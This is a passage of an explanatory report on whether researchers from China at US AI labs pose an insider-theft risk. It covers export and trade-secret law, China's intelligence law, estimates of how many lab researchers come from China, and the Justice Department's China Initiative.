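# Chinese-national and Chinese-origin researchers at US AI labs as a security question

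## Who is meant, what an insider can take and which laws apply

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and other leading US AI companies employ many researchers who grew up in China. US officials fear that some of them will carry secrets to Chinese firms or the Chinese state. At least one person has been convicted. Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, was found guilty by a jury in January 2026 of taking confidential files on the company's AI infrastructure. But people from China also do a large part of the research that produces such secrets. Excluding them would close one route for secrets to reach China, and it would also leave the labs with fewer researchers.

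Pressure to act rose during 2026. Former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July that US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*). *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by November OpenAI and Anthropic were hiring from the US intelligence services to defend themselves. Much of the public argument, though, fails to distinguish between groups of people whom the law treats differently.

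### Four groups of people

"Chinese researchers" can mean people in four legal positions. Some are Chinese nationals (citizens of the People's Republic of China) who work in the United States on a visa, and some are Chinese nationals with a green card, which gives them permanent residence. Others came from China and have since become US citizens. The rest are Americans born in the United States to families of Chinese descent, who come up in the debate mainly when someone mistakes them for members of another group. "Chinese-origin researcher" covers everyone who came from China, whatever their current citizenship, and excludes the US-born.

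One person can pass through three of these positions during a career, with the same skills and with parents in the same Chinese city throughout. US law treats that person differently at each stage, and the rules on access to technology change when they get a green card. If a company shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States, export law treats this as an export to that person's country, known as a "deemed export". According to the *Deemed Export FAQs* from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, these rules do not apply to permanent residents, naturalised citizens or protected persons such as refugees. An engineer from Hangzhou on a work visa may therefore need a licence before seeing a controlled chip design, but will not need one after getting a green card.

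The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons (Deemed Exports/Reexports)* (2024) classifies people by their most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, regardless of birthplace. A researcher from Beijing who became a Canadian citizen before moving to California therefore counts as Canadian. A company needs a licence to share technology with a foreign employee only if sending it to that employee's country would require one, and published work falls outside the rules. The rules govern what an employee may see after starting work, but they do not regulate hiring.

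| Group | Deemed-export rules | What immigration authorities can do |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese national on a visa | Apply, with exceptions such as refugees | Refuse or revoke the visa |
| Chinese national with a green card | Do not apply | Seek removal on limited grounds, such as certain crimes |
| Naturalised American born in China | Do not apply | Nothing, unless a court finds that the person obtained citizenship unlawfully |
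| US-born American of Chinese descent | Do not apply | Nothing |

Criminal trade-secret law and the ordinary export rules apply to all four groups. A green-card holder who sends controlled technology to Shanghai, for example, has made an export under the export rules. An employer that sorted its staff by ancestry to close the legal gaps shown in the table would come into conflict with the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bars employment discrimination based on national origin.

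### What leaves with an employee

Insider transfer happens when someone with authorised access to confidential knowledge passes it to an outside party. It can involve a file of several terabytes or a single remembered sentence. *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (Toner, April 2026) divides an AI company's secrets into the trained model and the three inputs used to make it: algorithms, data and hardware. Toner, who heads the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023, ranks the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, first among these secrets. Anyone who obtains the weights gets the model's capabilities without the expert team, the months of work or the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that went into making it. The size of the file makes it awkward but not impossible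 to smuggle out. Stolen chip designs are of limited use without a factory that can make the chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC runs nearly all of those factories.

Algorithmic secrets are a different problem. They are unpublished methods, designs and experimental results that make a model better or cheaper to train, and Toner says one may fit into a sentence or two. They are found in source code, planning documents and internal chat. Tables of results can be as valuable as code, including those from failed experiments, because a rival who learns that a promising idea did not work at scale doesn't have to use computing time to find out. An employee who reads such a table on a screen and remembers the main result has copied no file, so software that watches for large downloads won't detect this.

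Tacit knowledge, the know-how a person carries in memory and skill, lies further along the same scale. It includes, for example, sensing when a training run is going wrong and what to try next. In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, Lohn (2026) illustrated its importance to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission with the machines that print the most advanced chips. Such a machine is very hard to build even with stolen designs, and keeping it running takes teams of engineers with decades of experience. Lohn, who also works at CSET, expects some of this protection to erode because companies are now writing down their working knowledge for AI agents to use, and a hacker can copy what has been written down. For now, people remain the best carriers of this knowledge. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security made a similar argument more than a decade ago to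 justify its review of foreign staff, saying that nothing discloses design know-how more effectively than working side by side.

Researchers can lawfully take much of this knowledge to a competitor. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have their headquarters in California, which voids almost all non-compete clauses, the contract terms that forbid an employee to join a rival. A researcher can resign from one of them and start at a competitor in Palo Alto or Beijing the following week. Trade secret law still limits what the researcher may use in the new job. Under the Ninth Circuit's *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined (18 U.S.C. § 1839(3))*, a model jury instruction for federal courts in California and other western states, facts that an employee has memorised can be trade secrets, but the skills, talents and abilities that the employee developed on the job cannot. A researcher may therefore use their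 skill at devising training recipes in a new job, but may be committing a crime if they remember the exact recipe of an unreleased model and give it to the new employer.

In practice the two are hard to tell apart, and a prosecutor has little evidence to show a jury when no files were taken. Advocates of restriction can fairly conclude that the only sure way to protect this kind of knowledge is to keep a person away from it. But that complicates their case once a researcher has worked in an American laboratory for some years. If suspicion drives the researcher out, they take everything they remember with them, and they may be most likely to use it in China.

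### Two federal crimes

Congress created both relevant offences in the Economic Espionage Act of 1996. Both concern a "trade secret". Under the Ninth Circuit's jury instruction, information is a trade secret if others who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means, if it has economic value because it is secret, and if its owner has taken reasonable measures to protect it. Slack internal security at a laboratory therefore makes it harder to prove in court that the information taken was a trade secret.

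For trade secret theft, section 1832 of the federal criminal code, the prosecution must prove four elements beyond a reasonable doubt under the Ninth Circuit's *23.15 Theft of Trade Secrets (18 U.S.C. § 1832)*:

1. The defendant intended to turn a trade secret to the economic benefit of someone other than its owner.
2. The secret relates to a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce, or one intended for it.
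3. The defendant intended or knew that the offence would injure an owner of the secret.
4. The defendant knowingly stole the information, copied or passed it on without authorisation, or received it knowing that it was stolen.

No foreign country need come into it. An engineer who takes files from one San Francisco start-up to another fits the description perfectly well.

Economic espionage under section 1831 has two elements, according to the Ninth Circuit's *23.14 Economic Espionage (18 U.S.C. § 1831)*. The defendant must have intended or known that the act would benefit a foreign government, foreign instrumentality or foreign agent, and must knowingly have stolen, copied, passed on or received a trade secret in one of the ways that also count as theft. The prosecution need not prove injury to the owner or a link to commerce, and the benefit need not be economic. A "foreign instrumentality"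 is any body that a foreign government substantially owns, controls, sponsors, commands, manages or dominates. A state-owned Chinese company meets that test, but a private company does not meet it merely because it is Chinese.

Under the U.S. Code's *Economic espionage* section, an individual faces up to 15 years in prison and a $5 million fine, and an organisation faces a fine of up to $10 million or three times the value of the secret to it, whichever is greater. The next section, on trade secret theft, sets a maximum of 10 years in prison for an individual and a fine of $5 million or three times the value for an organisation, whichever is greater. An individual's fine for theft is subject to the general federal maximum, which the Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* (2014) gives as $250,000. Attempts and conspiracies carry the same maximum penalties,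 even if the information was not a trade secret, as long as the defendant reasonably believed it was.

Lawyers have disputed how closely a foreign government must be involved in a theft for it to count as espionage. The commentary to the Ninth Circuit instruction ties the espionage charge to evidence of "foreign government sponsored or coordinated intelligence activity". Ding's lawyers made a similar argument, which Judge Vince Chhabria rejected in April 2025. According to Courthouse News' *Ex-Google employee must face charges of stealing AI secrets* (2025), Chhabria held that the statute requires neither state sponsorship nor actual disclosure of the secret, only that the defendant intend or know that the theft will benefit a foreign government. He also held that the benefit must go to the Chinese government, and that a benefit to China as a country or a financial gain for the defendant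 is not enough. On that reading, an engineer who takes files to get rich at a private firm in Shenzhen commits theft, but commits espionage only if he intends or knows that the Chinese government will benefit.

### What the Chinese state can demand, threaten or offer

Advocates of restriction argue that an engineer's intentions may not settle the matter, because Beijing can pressure people who do not want to help it. They usually cite the National Intelligence Law of June 2017. Article 7 obliges organisations and citizens to "support, assist, and cooperate with" state intelligence work. Within weeks of the law's passage, Tanner (2017) warned in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law* that it created a positive duty to help, whereas earlier security laws had mostly told citizens to guard against spies. Tanner added that Article 14 allowed intelligence agencies to demand that help. The law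 does not define "intelligence work", ties it to a concept of national security broad enough to include the economy and technology, and states no right to refuse.

Other lawyers read the text more narrowly. Jeremy Daum, writing for the website China Law Translate in 2024, thought it far from clear that Article 7 was meant to make citizens gather or share information. He pointed out that the law punishes people who obstruct intelligence work but sets no penalty for merely failing to help, and that Article 11 describes the intelligence as information about foreign-linked conduct that endangers China. Analysts also disagree about whether the law applies outside China. In 2018 the telecoms company Huawei submitted in its own defence a Chinese law firm's opinion that the law does not reach employees of Huawei's overseas subsidiaries. Carlsson (2025), in *Kinas underrättelselag*, a brief for the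 Swedish National China Centre, concludes that it covers Chinese citizens wherever they live. The US government's own warning, in the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Safeguarding Our Future* (2023), concerns Chinese nationals whom US companies employ in China, rather than those working in the United States.

The dispute over the law's wording probably matters less than the attention it gets would suggest. Daum grants that a person would find it hard to resist a direct request from the security services, whatever Article 7 means. Carlsson, on the other side of the dispute, reaches much the same conclusion, arguing that the law confirmed an existing practice and that the power of the party-state makes refusal difficult with or without a statute. The law is strong evidence of what Beijing thinks it is entitled to ask of its citizens, but it doesn't show how often Beijing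 asks. Tanner, Carlsson and the counterintelligence centre cite no case in which officials used the law to extract technology from a researcher in the United States.

Pressure on relatives does not depend on the law. Carlsson observes that family ties or property in China can give the authorities a hold over people abroad, so citizenship means less in practice than on paper. Beijing does not recognise dual nationality, and it does not always accept that someone has stopped being Chinese. It maintains, for example, that Gui Minhai, a Swedish citizen, has resumed his Chinese citizenship. As an example of coercion, Lohn cites Operation Fox Hunt, a campaign to bring home people abroad whom Beijing calls fugitives. The campaign is good evidence that the Chinese state will pursue individuals on foreign soil, but it is an extrapolation, though not a wild one, to suppose that the state uses the same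 methods to obtain training recipes. Where pressure comes through family, citizenship is a poor guide to who is exposed, since a naturalised American with parents in China may be easier to coerce than a Chinese national whose whole family has emigrated.

Talent programmes are state schemes that pay or support experts abroad to work in or for China. They are much better documented, because Beijing recruited openly for the best known, the Thousand Talents Program. Their significance is less clear, since accepting a Chinese salary is not in itself trade secret theft, and a state that wants good scientists has ordinary reasons to pay for them. A recruit commits an offence by bringing along an employer's secrets, or by concealing the arrangement from a US funder that requires disclosure. Lohn adds that US policies which repelled foreign researchers helped China's recruitment drive, and advises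 Congress to attract and keep such people.

### Other routes to the same knowledge

An insider is one of several ways for a Chinese laboratory to learn what an American one knows. Hackers are another. In 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging and took details of how the company develops its technology, which an employee could also have taken. *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says* (Stan, 2026) reports a more recent attempt, in which hackers whom the security firm Proofpoint links to China posed as somebody from Anthropic and as a former White House official to try to get the passwords of AI policy experts. Distillation, in which a developer puts a very large number of questions to a rival's model and trains its own model on the answers, requires no break-in. Toner cites Anthropic's count of more than 16 million such exchanges, through over 24,000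 accounts, by the Chinese firms DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. In September 2026 three US security agencies warned about the practice, as Townsend (2026) reported in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*. Distillation cannot reproduce a whole model, but it can shorten the work of building one. Smuggled chips supply computing power, and published papers are open to everybody. Chinese laboratories also invent things for themselves. Toner told the senators that Chinese AI scientists are "genuinely innovative" and that a policy built on the assumption that they only steal would be a mistake.

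Neither Toner nor Lohn estimates how much of China's progress has come through insiders. Toner thinks there is too little public evidence to say how much even distillation has contributed, though its traces are far easier to count. The share of leaks that a ban on Chinese nationals would stop is therefore unknown. Such a ban would also not stop spies of other nationalities. IANS's *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (2026) reports that in December 2026 *The New York Times*, after more than 20 interviews and a search of court records, found that US AI companies faced threats from China, Russia, Persian Gulf states and corporate competitors.

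## How many leading US AI researchers come from China

The leading US labs do not publish how many Chinese nationals they employ, so nobody outside them knows the number. Researchers and journalists have instead counted people who are easier to trace, such as authors at AI conferences, highly cited scientists and the names on a leaked staff list. Their figures for the share who come from China vary from 15% to more than 60%, mostly because they counted different groups.

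Both sides of the argument over restricting Chinese researchers need to know what share of lab researchers come from China. A lab that lost 5% of its researchers could probably replace them, but one that lost 40% might have to abandon some of its work. The share also affects how to interpret the court record. If people from China make up a third of a lab's research staff, about a third of its insider thefts would involve them even if they were no more likely to steal than anyone else.

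### The Global AI Talent Tracker

The most widely quoted figures come from the Global AI Talent Tracker, first published in June 2020 by MacroPolo, a think tank that belonged to the Paulson Institute in Chicago. It drew on papers from NeurIPS, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, which many people in the industry consider the top AI research conference. In 2019 the conference accepted 1,428 papers, or 21.6% of those submitted. MacroPolo treated their authors as roughly the top 20% of AI researchers, although strictly they had written the top fifth of the papers submitted to one conference. MacroPolo then recorded where each of a sample of 675 authors had earned a first degree, gone to graduate school and was currently working.

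Conference papers list their authors' employers but not their nationalities, so MacroPolo used the country of each researcher's first degree as a stand-in for origin. A researcher with a bachelor's degree from Peking University counts as Chinese and one with a bachelor's from MIT counts as American, regardless of citizenship. The method works tolerably well because most people go to university in the country where they grew up and researchers tend to list their degrees on their web pages.

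By this measure, China was already the largest source of such researchers in 2019. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) reports that 29% of the sample had a first degree from China, 20% from the United States and 17% from Europe. Sheehan co-wrote the first edition and now works at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington. But 59% of the sample worked at US institutions, compared with 11% at Chinese ones. Within the US-based group, 31% had a first degree from the United States, 27% from China, and 11% each from Europe and India. A random sample the size of that group, about 400 people, has a margin of error of four or five percentage points, so the data could not show whether the United States or China had supplied more of them.

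MacroPolo's *America's Got AI Talent* (2020) includes current graduate students in its "US-based" group and assigns each institution to the country where it has its headquarters. A scientist at Microsoft's Beijing laboratory therefore counts as working for a US institution, although no US visa rule would affect that job.

MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) used the NeurIPS conference of December 2022, which accepted 2,671 papers. It found that 38% of US-based researchers had a first degree from China and 37% had one from the United States. The combined share was 75%, up from 58% three years earlier. A one-point gap means nothing in a sample like this, so the common claim that Chinese researchers "outnumber" Americans in American AI has very little support. The rise in the Chinese share from 27% to 38% over those three years is harder to attribute to chance.

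MacroPolo closed in 2025, but two teams have since repeated its study with authors from that December's NeurIPS conference. The Economist traced almost 4,000 authors from a random sample of 600 papers for a 2026 article. Damien Ma and Binyi Yang used AI tools to trace more than 10,000 of the conference's 25,677 authors for the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, published in September 2026.

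| Conference | Who counted | All authors: first degree in China | US-based authors: first degree in China | US-based authors: first degree in the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2019 | MacroPolo | 29% | 27% | 31% |
| NeurIPS 2022 | MacroPolo | 47% | 38% | 37% |
| NeurIPS 2025 | The Economist | 51% | about 35% | about 35% |
| NeurIPS 2025 | Carnegie Endowment | 57% | about 42% | not given |

The 42% in the table is inferred from MacroPolo's 38% for 2022 and the rise of four percentage points since then that Ma and Yang report. It is noticeably higher than the 35% in The Economist, perhaps because the two teams differed in how they treated authors whose degrees they could not find. Reports of the older data also differ slightly. Sheehan and Zhuang put the share of all 2022 authors who worked in the United States at 42%, while Ma and Yang put it at 46%. It would be unwise to treat any of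 these figures as accurate to within less than about five percentage points. By all these estimates, somewhere between a third and two-fifths of US-based authors in 2022 and 2025 had started out at a Chinese university, and the share was lower in 2019.

The 57% figure covers authors worldwide, and according to the Carnegie Endowment, 69% of those with a Chinese first degree work in China. The figure reflects the growth of Chinese science. People often use it to describe the staff of American institutions, which overstates their Chinese share by at least 15 points.

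The new data also change the results of a calculation MacroPolo made in 2020, which assumed that the US government cancelled the visas and immigration status of every researcher from China and that all of them went back. On the 2019 figures, the United States would have lost 29% of its top-tier researchers, and the number in China would have more than doubled. On the 2025 figures, the United States would lose between 35% and 42%, but China's total would grow by only about a third, because China now has many more researchers of its own. Assuming that everyone would go back exaggerates China's gain, since some would surely move to Britain or Canada instead, but it doesn't change the US loss.

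### A tracker that is not the tracker

Another set of figures is almost certainly not MacroPolo's, although it looks like a newer edition of its work. When MacroPolo shut down, it left a notice on its archive site saying that no new work would appear there. The notice was still up on 1 January 2026, but by November somebody had turned the site into an "independent research platform". Its operator is not named and does not claim any connection with the Paulson Institute.

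The site's page *The Global AI Talent Tracker* offers a "Version 3.0" with data labelled NeurIPS 2024, ICML 2024 and ICLR 2025, the last two being other large AI conferences. The numbers are inconsistent. The site's operators say they identified everyone who wrote an accepted paper, 4,622 people in all, yet they list 3,587 papers for NeurIPS 2024 alone. That is barely more than one author per paper, while NeurIPS 2025 had more than four. They say 38% of these researchers trained in China, but the site's home page, *Mapping AI's Global Landscape*, gives 47%, the figure from MacroPolo's genuine edition for 2022. They also say only 11% of China-trained researchers still work in China, down from 16% in 2019, but MacroPolo's figure for 2019 was 34%.

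A July 2026 article on Just Security, a website about law and national security, repeats figures from this source. The figures make America look far more dependent on Chinese talent, and China far worse at keeping it, than the genuine counts do. People who argue for openness have an obvious reason to like these figures but should not use them.

### The most influential researchers

The tracker counts a PhD student with one accepted paper the same as a scientist who has led the field for 20 years. In a 2023 study from CSET, the Georgetown centre that Toner heads, Sara Abdulla and Husanjot Chahal looked only at people with outstanding records. They drew up three lists of 100 researchers each at US institutions, ranked by the number of AI papers they had published between 2010 and 2021, by citations to those papers, and by h-index, which is the largest number n for which a researcher has n papers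 with at least n citations each. Some people appeared on more than one list, so the lists covered 217 people.

Abdulla and Chahal then checked CVs, LinkedIn profiles, official biographies and press articles to find out where the researchers came from. At least 152 of the 217, or 70%, were foreign-born or foreign-educated. China was the most common country of origin, with 50, followed by India with 14, the United Kingdom with 10 and Taiwan with nine.

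The 70% figure is less precise than it sounds. "Foreign-educated" covers anyone who attended high school or took any degree outside the United States, so an American with a doctorate from Oxford would qualify. Abdulla and Chahal left out everyone whose background they could not establish, and they make no claims about anyone's immigration status.

The 50 researchers from China make up 23% of the 217, well below the share among recent NeurIPS authors. Age probably accounts for much of the difference. A ranking by 12 years of output favours long careers, and most people on the lists were late in their careers or retired by 2022. Most of the foreign group had probably moved to the United States before 2010. About 74% of the 217 held university posts while publishing, although companies employed 61 of the 100 most cited. The study is good evidence about the generation that built the field and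 trained its students, but weaker evidence about the people now running experiments at OpenAI or Anthropic, many of whom were still at school or university for much of those 12 years.

As of September 2022, 87% of the foreign-born or foreign-educated researchers still had a post at a US institution, including some who also held a post abroad. The share who worked only for US institutions ranged from 73% on the list of researchers with the highest h-indexes to 85% on the list of those with the most papers. CSET does not give a separate rate for the 50 from China, so the figures do not show whether that group was more likely to leave than the others.

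### Counts at named companies

Two counts cover Meta's Superintelligence Lab. When Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced the lab in June 2025, he named 11 researchers who were joining it. Metz and Tan (2025), in *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research*, report that all 11 were immigrants and that seven were born in China, according to a memo seen by *The New York Times*. A leaked list of the lab's researchers, cited by *The Economist*, described half of them as from China.

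These are the highest figures for any US lab, and the group is very unusual. Zuckerberg was assembling a small team for his most ambitious project, and one or two different hires would have moved the share among the 11 by ten points or more. "From China" on a leaked list might refer to a birthplace, a passport or a university, and each would give a different count. Still, if Meta had excluded everyone born in China, it would have had to replace most of the people Zuckerberg chose to highlight. That is better evidence of the harm a ban would do at the very top of the field than a conference average is.

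The figure for OpenAI is much lower. The Economist examined 483 people whom OpenAI credited as contributors to GPT-5, the model it released in August 2025, and found that 15%, or about 72 people, had at least one degree from a Chinese institution. The list includes marketing, design and leadership staff as well as researchers, which probably lowers the share. If a third of the 483 did no research and none of that third had studied in China, the share among the rest would be about 22%. The count also misses anyone who grew up in China but earned every degree abroad. Even generous allowances for both problems are unlikely to raise the 15% to the half reported at Meta, so the two companies may really differ.

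Impressions based on researchers' faces and names are much weaker evidence than this. When OpenAI introduced its Images 2.0 model in a live broadcast in April 2026, people on social media remarked that at least half of the young Asian researchers around its chief executive, Sam Altman, were of Chinese descent. *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), a summary by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 of an article by Ma in *The Washington Post*, reports the remark. Viewers cannot tell a Chinese national from a US-born American of Chinese descent by face and name. If an employer or investigator used the same method, confusing the two would do the American more harm.

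CSET researchers reported in 2020 that more than 66% of the US-based companies on *Forbes* magazine's list of the "most promising" AI start-ups had at least one immigrant founder. This available figure for founders covers immigrants from every country and does not separate out those from China. It suggests that rules aimed at established labs would also affect start-ups, because some of the researchers they discouraged would otherwise have started companies.

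### From a first degree to a passport

Nearly all of these counts infer origin from where a researcher studied, which produces errors in both directions. In an earlier study of NeurIPS authors, MacroPolo (2019) used the location of a researcher's high school where it could find one, and warned that high schools and first degrees were both imperfect guides to origin. Under the tracker's method, which goes by first degree, Kaiming He, now at MIT and Google DeepMind, would count as Chinese because he took his at Tsinghua University in Beijing. So would a Korean who took a first degree at Tsinghua before moving to California. Fei-Fei Li, who co-founded the start-up World Labs, grew up in Sichuan but would count as American because her first degree is from Princeton.

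Mistakes of this kind may roughly cancel out in a large sample. Even careful authors make the more serious error of reading the result as a count of citizens. The 2023 MacroPolo edition measured how many people worked outside the country of their first degree, then called them "foreign nationals". Someone who left Wuhan for a doctorate in 2003 and became a US citizen in 2016 would count as a foreign national.

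The tracker's "Chinese-origin" group includes people on visas, people with green cards and naturalised Americans. A ban on Chinese citizens would reach only the first two. How the group divides among the three is unknown, but according to CSET, about 74% of foreign-born graduates from top US doctoral programmes in AI said they planned to apply for permanent residence or citizenship once they could. Chinese applicants for one of the main green cards for people with advanced degrees had to wait about four years at the time. On that evidence, senior researchers from China are likely to have a green card or a US passport, and those on visas are likely to be younger. A typical lab would then have fewer Chinese nationals than Chinese-origin researchers, perhaps far fewer. The tracker leaves out Chinese nationals who studied only in the United States, and counting them would narrow the gap.

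Official statistics record the citizenship of students. The White House's *AI Talent Report* (2025) found that people without US citizenship earned nearly half of the AI-relevant PhDs awarded by American universities. This figure covers all foreign nationalities and counts people at graduation, before some go home and others become permanent residents.

Conference authors are also a poor sample of lab employees. Of the 100 Chinese-origin authors from 2019 whom Sheehan and Zhuang followed up in 2025, 87 were still at US institutions, but only 41 worked for US companies, which included Apple and Tesla as well as the labs that build the most advanced models. The labs have reasons to keep their best results out of conferences, so the people who know the most valuable algorithmic secrets may be the least likely to appear in the data. The Economist adds that researchers in China have stronger incentives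 to present at NeurIPS, because they often need papers at top conferences to win promotion. This inflates China's share of the world total, but its effect on the make-up of the American group is less clear, since researchers in the US face American promotion rules wherever they took their first degree.

A conference figure of 35% or 42% could be too high or too low for a frontier lab. The GPT-5 list suggests that it is too high for OpenAI, and the Meta list suggests that it is too low for an elite team. But on all of these counts, researchers from China are too large a group for American AI to exclude without significant harm. Even the lowest count, which includes marketing staff in its denominator, is roughly one contributor in seven.

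The labs could supply better numbers. US employers have to check every new hire's right to work, and a company that handles controlled technology needs to know which employees are foreign persons and what citizenship they hold. An anonymous table of research staff by legal status would show how many people each proposed restriction would affect, but none of the leading labs has published one.

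## The Justice Department's China Initiative, 2018 to 2022

The United States has already run one programme that treated links to China as a reason to scrutinise researchers more closely. From November 2018 to February 2022, the Justice Department grouped its cases against economic espionage, hacking, hidden foreign funding and much else as the China Initiative. Few of the cases concerned AI, and the programme ended nine months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In the debate over AI labs, advocates of restriction still cite the thieves it caught, while opponents cite the scientists it charged but could not convict. Both have a point, because these two groups mostly came from different kinds of case.

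### Ten goals and 94 offices

Attorney General Jeff Sessions launched the programme on 1 November 2018 and put John Demers, head of the department's National Security Division, in charge. Sessions set it ten goals, listed in the Department of Justice's *Attorney General Jeff Session’s China Initiative Fact Sheet* (2018). The first was to find the most important trade secret cases and give investigators the resources to finish them. The second was to develop a strategy for "non-traditional collectors", by which the department meant researchers in laboratories, universities and defence companies whom China was co-opting into transferring technology. The other goals covered issues ranging from unregistered lobbyists to bribery by Chinese companies.

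On the same day, the department announced charges against three individuals, the Taiwanese chipmaker UMC and the Chinese state-owned company Fujian Jinhua over the alleged theft of memory-chip secrets from the American firm Micron. It was the kind of case Sessions had described, in which a state-owned company stood to gain from a valuable secret. UMC pleaded guilty to trade secret theft in 2020 and agreed to pay $60 million. Fujian Jinhua went to trial, and a federal judge acquitted it in February 2024.

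Five US attorneys, the chief federal prosecutors of their districts, sat on the programme's working group. Lewis (2020), in *Criminalizing China*, quotes Demers as hoping that each of the 94 US attorneys' offices would bring cases. He said that one a year would be great, and added, "If you do none, that's understandable and you'll get there next year." The Asian American Scholar Forum's *The China Initiative* (2024) objects that he had no apparent reason to believe that such crimes were occurring in every district. Andrew Lelling, the US attorney in Massachusetts and a member of the working group, told the journal *Science* that he wanted "a little bit of fear out there" to make people aware of the problem.

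Carol Lam, a former US attorney in San Diego, compared the initiative to an earlier campaign against illegal firearms that Washington had imposed on every office. Districts without a serious gun problem took cases away from local prosecutors, with no net fall in crime there. In *Commentary by Carol Lam for the Committee of 100* (2021), she suggested that the same pressure was now leading investigators to stretch the facts. Lewis, a law professor, objected to the name itself. She could find no earlier Justice Department initiative named after a country, and she argued that the label attached suspicion to anyone with a connection to China, even though criminal guilt is individual. She did not accuse the department of deliberately choosing defendants by ethnicity.

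### From stolen secrets to grant forms

By its second year, the programme was spending much of its effort on alleged false statements and omissions. According to the Department of Justice's *The China Initiative* (2020), a review of that year, prosecutors brought three new economic espionage cases, bringing the total since the launch to five. They also charged ten academics with crimes including fraud, false statements, tax offences and smuggling, and accused six people studying in the United States of hiding ties to the Chinese military on their visa applications.

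Lawyers and journalists came to call many of these "research integrity" cases. In a typical case, prosecutors said that a professor with a US government grant had concealed a post, a contract or a talent-programme award in China. They did not have to allege that anything secret had gone to China, and they seldom did. The department justified these cases by arguing that universities and funding agencies cannot judge conflicts of interest they do not know about. It conceded that joining a talent programme was not in itself a crime and that the research might not be a trade secret.

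That is a legitimate reason to enforce disclosure rules, but it is odd to make them the focus of a campaign against theft, because academic scientists build their careers by publishing their work. Andrew Kim, a lawyer who studied a quarter-century of trade secret prosecutions, found that only 3% of the cases involved secrets taken from academic or government research institutions.

The department never defined what made a case part of the China Initiative, so the most useful count came from journalists. In December 2021 Eileen Guo, Jess Aloe and Karen Hao published a database in *MIT Technology Review* with the article *The US crackdown on Chinese economic espionage is a mess*. They found 77 cases and more than 150 defendants, including companies. Of the 148 individuals, 130 (88%) were of Chinese heritage. Only 19 cases, a quarter, included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act, which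 covers ordinary trade secret theft as well as espionage for a foreign government. Another 23 were research integrity cases, a category that made up about half of the new cases announced in 2020. Prosecutors had convicted about a quarter of the defendants by the time of publication.

The department's web page was a poor guide to the initiative's results because staff removed unsuccessful prosecutions, which inflated any success rate calculated from the list. Internal Department of Justice emails show that in November 2021 a former spokesman told the press office that *MIT Technology Review* had been asking about the list, including why it contained a man extradited for financing a turtle-trafficking ring. Officials removed the turtle case, which had nothing to do with China, along with cases that had ended in dismissal or acquittal, and added the recent conviction of a Chinese intelligence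 officer. The original press releases stayed online with a note about the outcome. APA Justice's *Watch Out for Unexplained Changes in the DOJ Online Report* counted at least 20 cases removed and about four added.

### Were nearly all the charges dropped?

One in four defendants charged under the China Initiative was convicted. Most of the others had not won their cases. Many had never appeared in court, and results differed widely by type of case. The conviction rate is therefore weaker evidence than it seems for the common criticism that the initiative collapsed in court and that prosecutors dropped nearly everything.

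| Type of case | Typical result |
|---|---|
| Trade secret theft and economic espionage | Mostly convictions when the defendant was in US custody, with some acquittals |
| Hacking from China | Charges still open, because the defendants are out of reach |
| Hidden military ties on visa forms | Prosecutors dropped five cases together in July 2021 |
| Hidden Chinese ties on grant forms | Mixed: dismissals, acquittals, guilty pleas and a few convictions at trial |

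The hacking cases lower the conviction rate regardless of how strong the evidence is. In 2020, for example, prosecutors charged members of the People's Liberation Army with breaking into the credit agency Equifax, but a trial is unlikely unless the officers travel to a country that will extradite them. Such indictments serve to expose an operation and embarrass a government, so it makes no sense to count them as failed prosecutions.

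In July 2021 the department dropped five visa cases against Chinese researchers it had accused of concealing military ties. Shortly before, prosecutors had disclosed a report in which FBI analysts doubted whether the visa form's question about military service was clear enough for medical scientists at Chinese military universities and hospitals. The department said only that recent developments had prompted it to re-examine the cases and that dismissal was in the interest of justice. In its 2020 review, it had reported that a large number of researchers with undeclared military ties left the country after the closure of China's consulate in Houston and the FBI interviews that led to these charges, though nobody has shown how many of them had taken anything.

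Prosecutions of academics over grant forms had mixed results. By September 2021 prosecutors had indicted nearly two dozen academics, and more of the cases had ended in dismissals than in convictions, according to Law360's *Overheated*. Several convictions followed. In December 2021 a jury found Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist who is not of Chinese descent, guilty of lying about his part in the Thousand Talents Program and of tax and bank-reporting offences. An engineering professor at the University of Arkansas pleaded guilty to making a false statement to the FBI. A rheumatologist at Ohio State University had already been sentenced to 37 months in prison for concealing Chinese ties while using US grant money.

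Prosecutors did badly when they tried to prosecute incomplete forms as fraud. That criticism is more accurate than the claim that nearly all cases were dropped, which is close to true only for the visa cases. The claim is wrong for the academics and for the programme as a whole.

### Forms that did not prove fraud

A prosecutor charging wire fraud has to prove a scheme to get money or property by deception. For a charge of making a false statement to the government, the prosecutor has to prove that the falsehood was material, meaning it could have influenced an official decision. A scientist may fill in a form wrongly, even knowingly, without committing either crime, and three cases failed for this reason.

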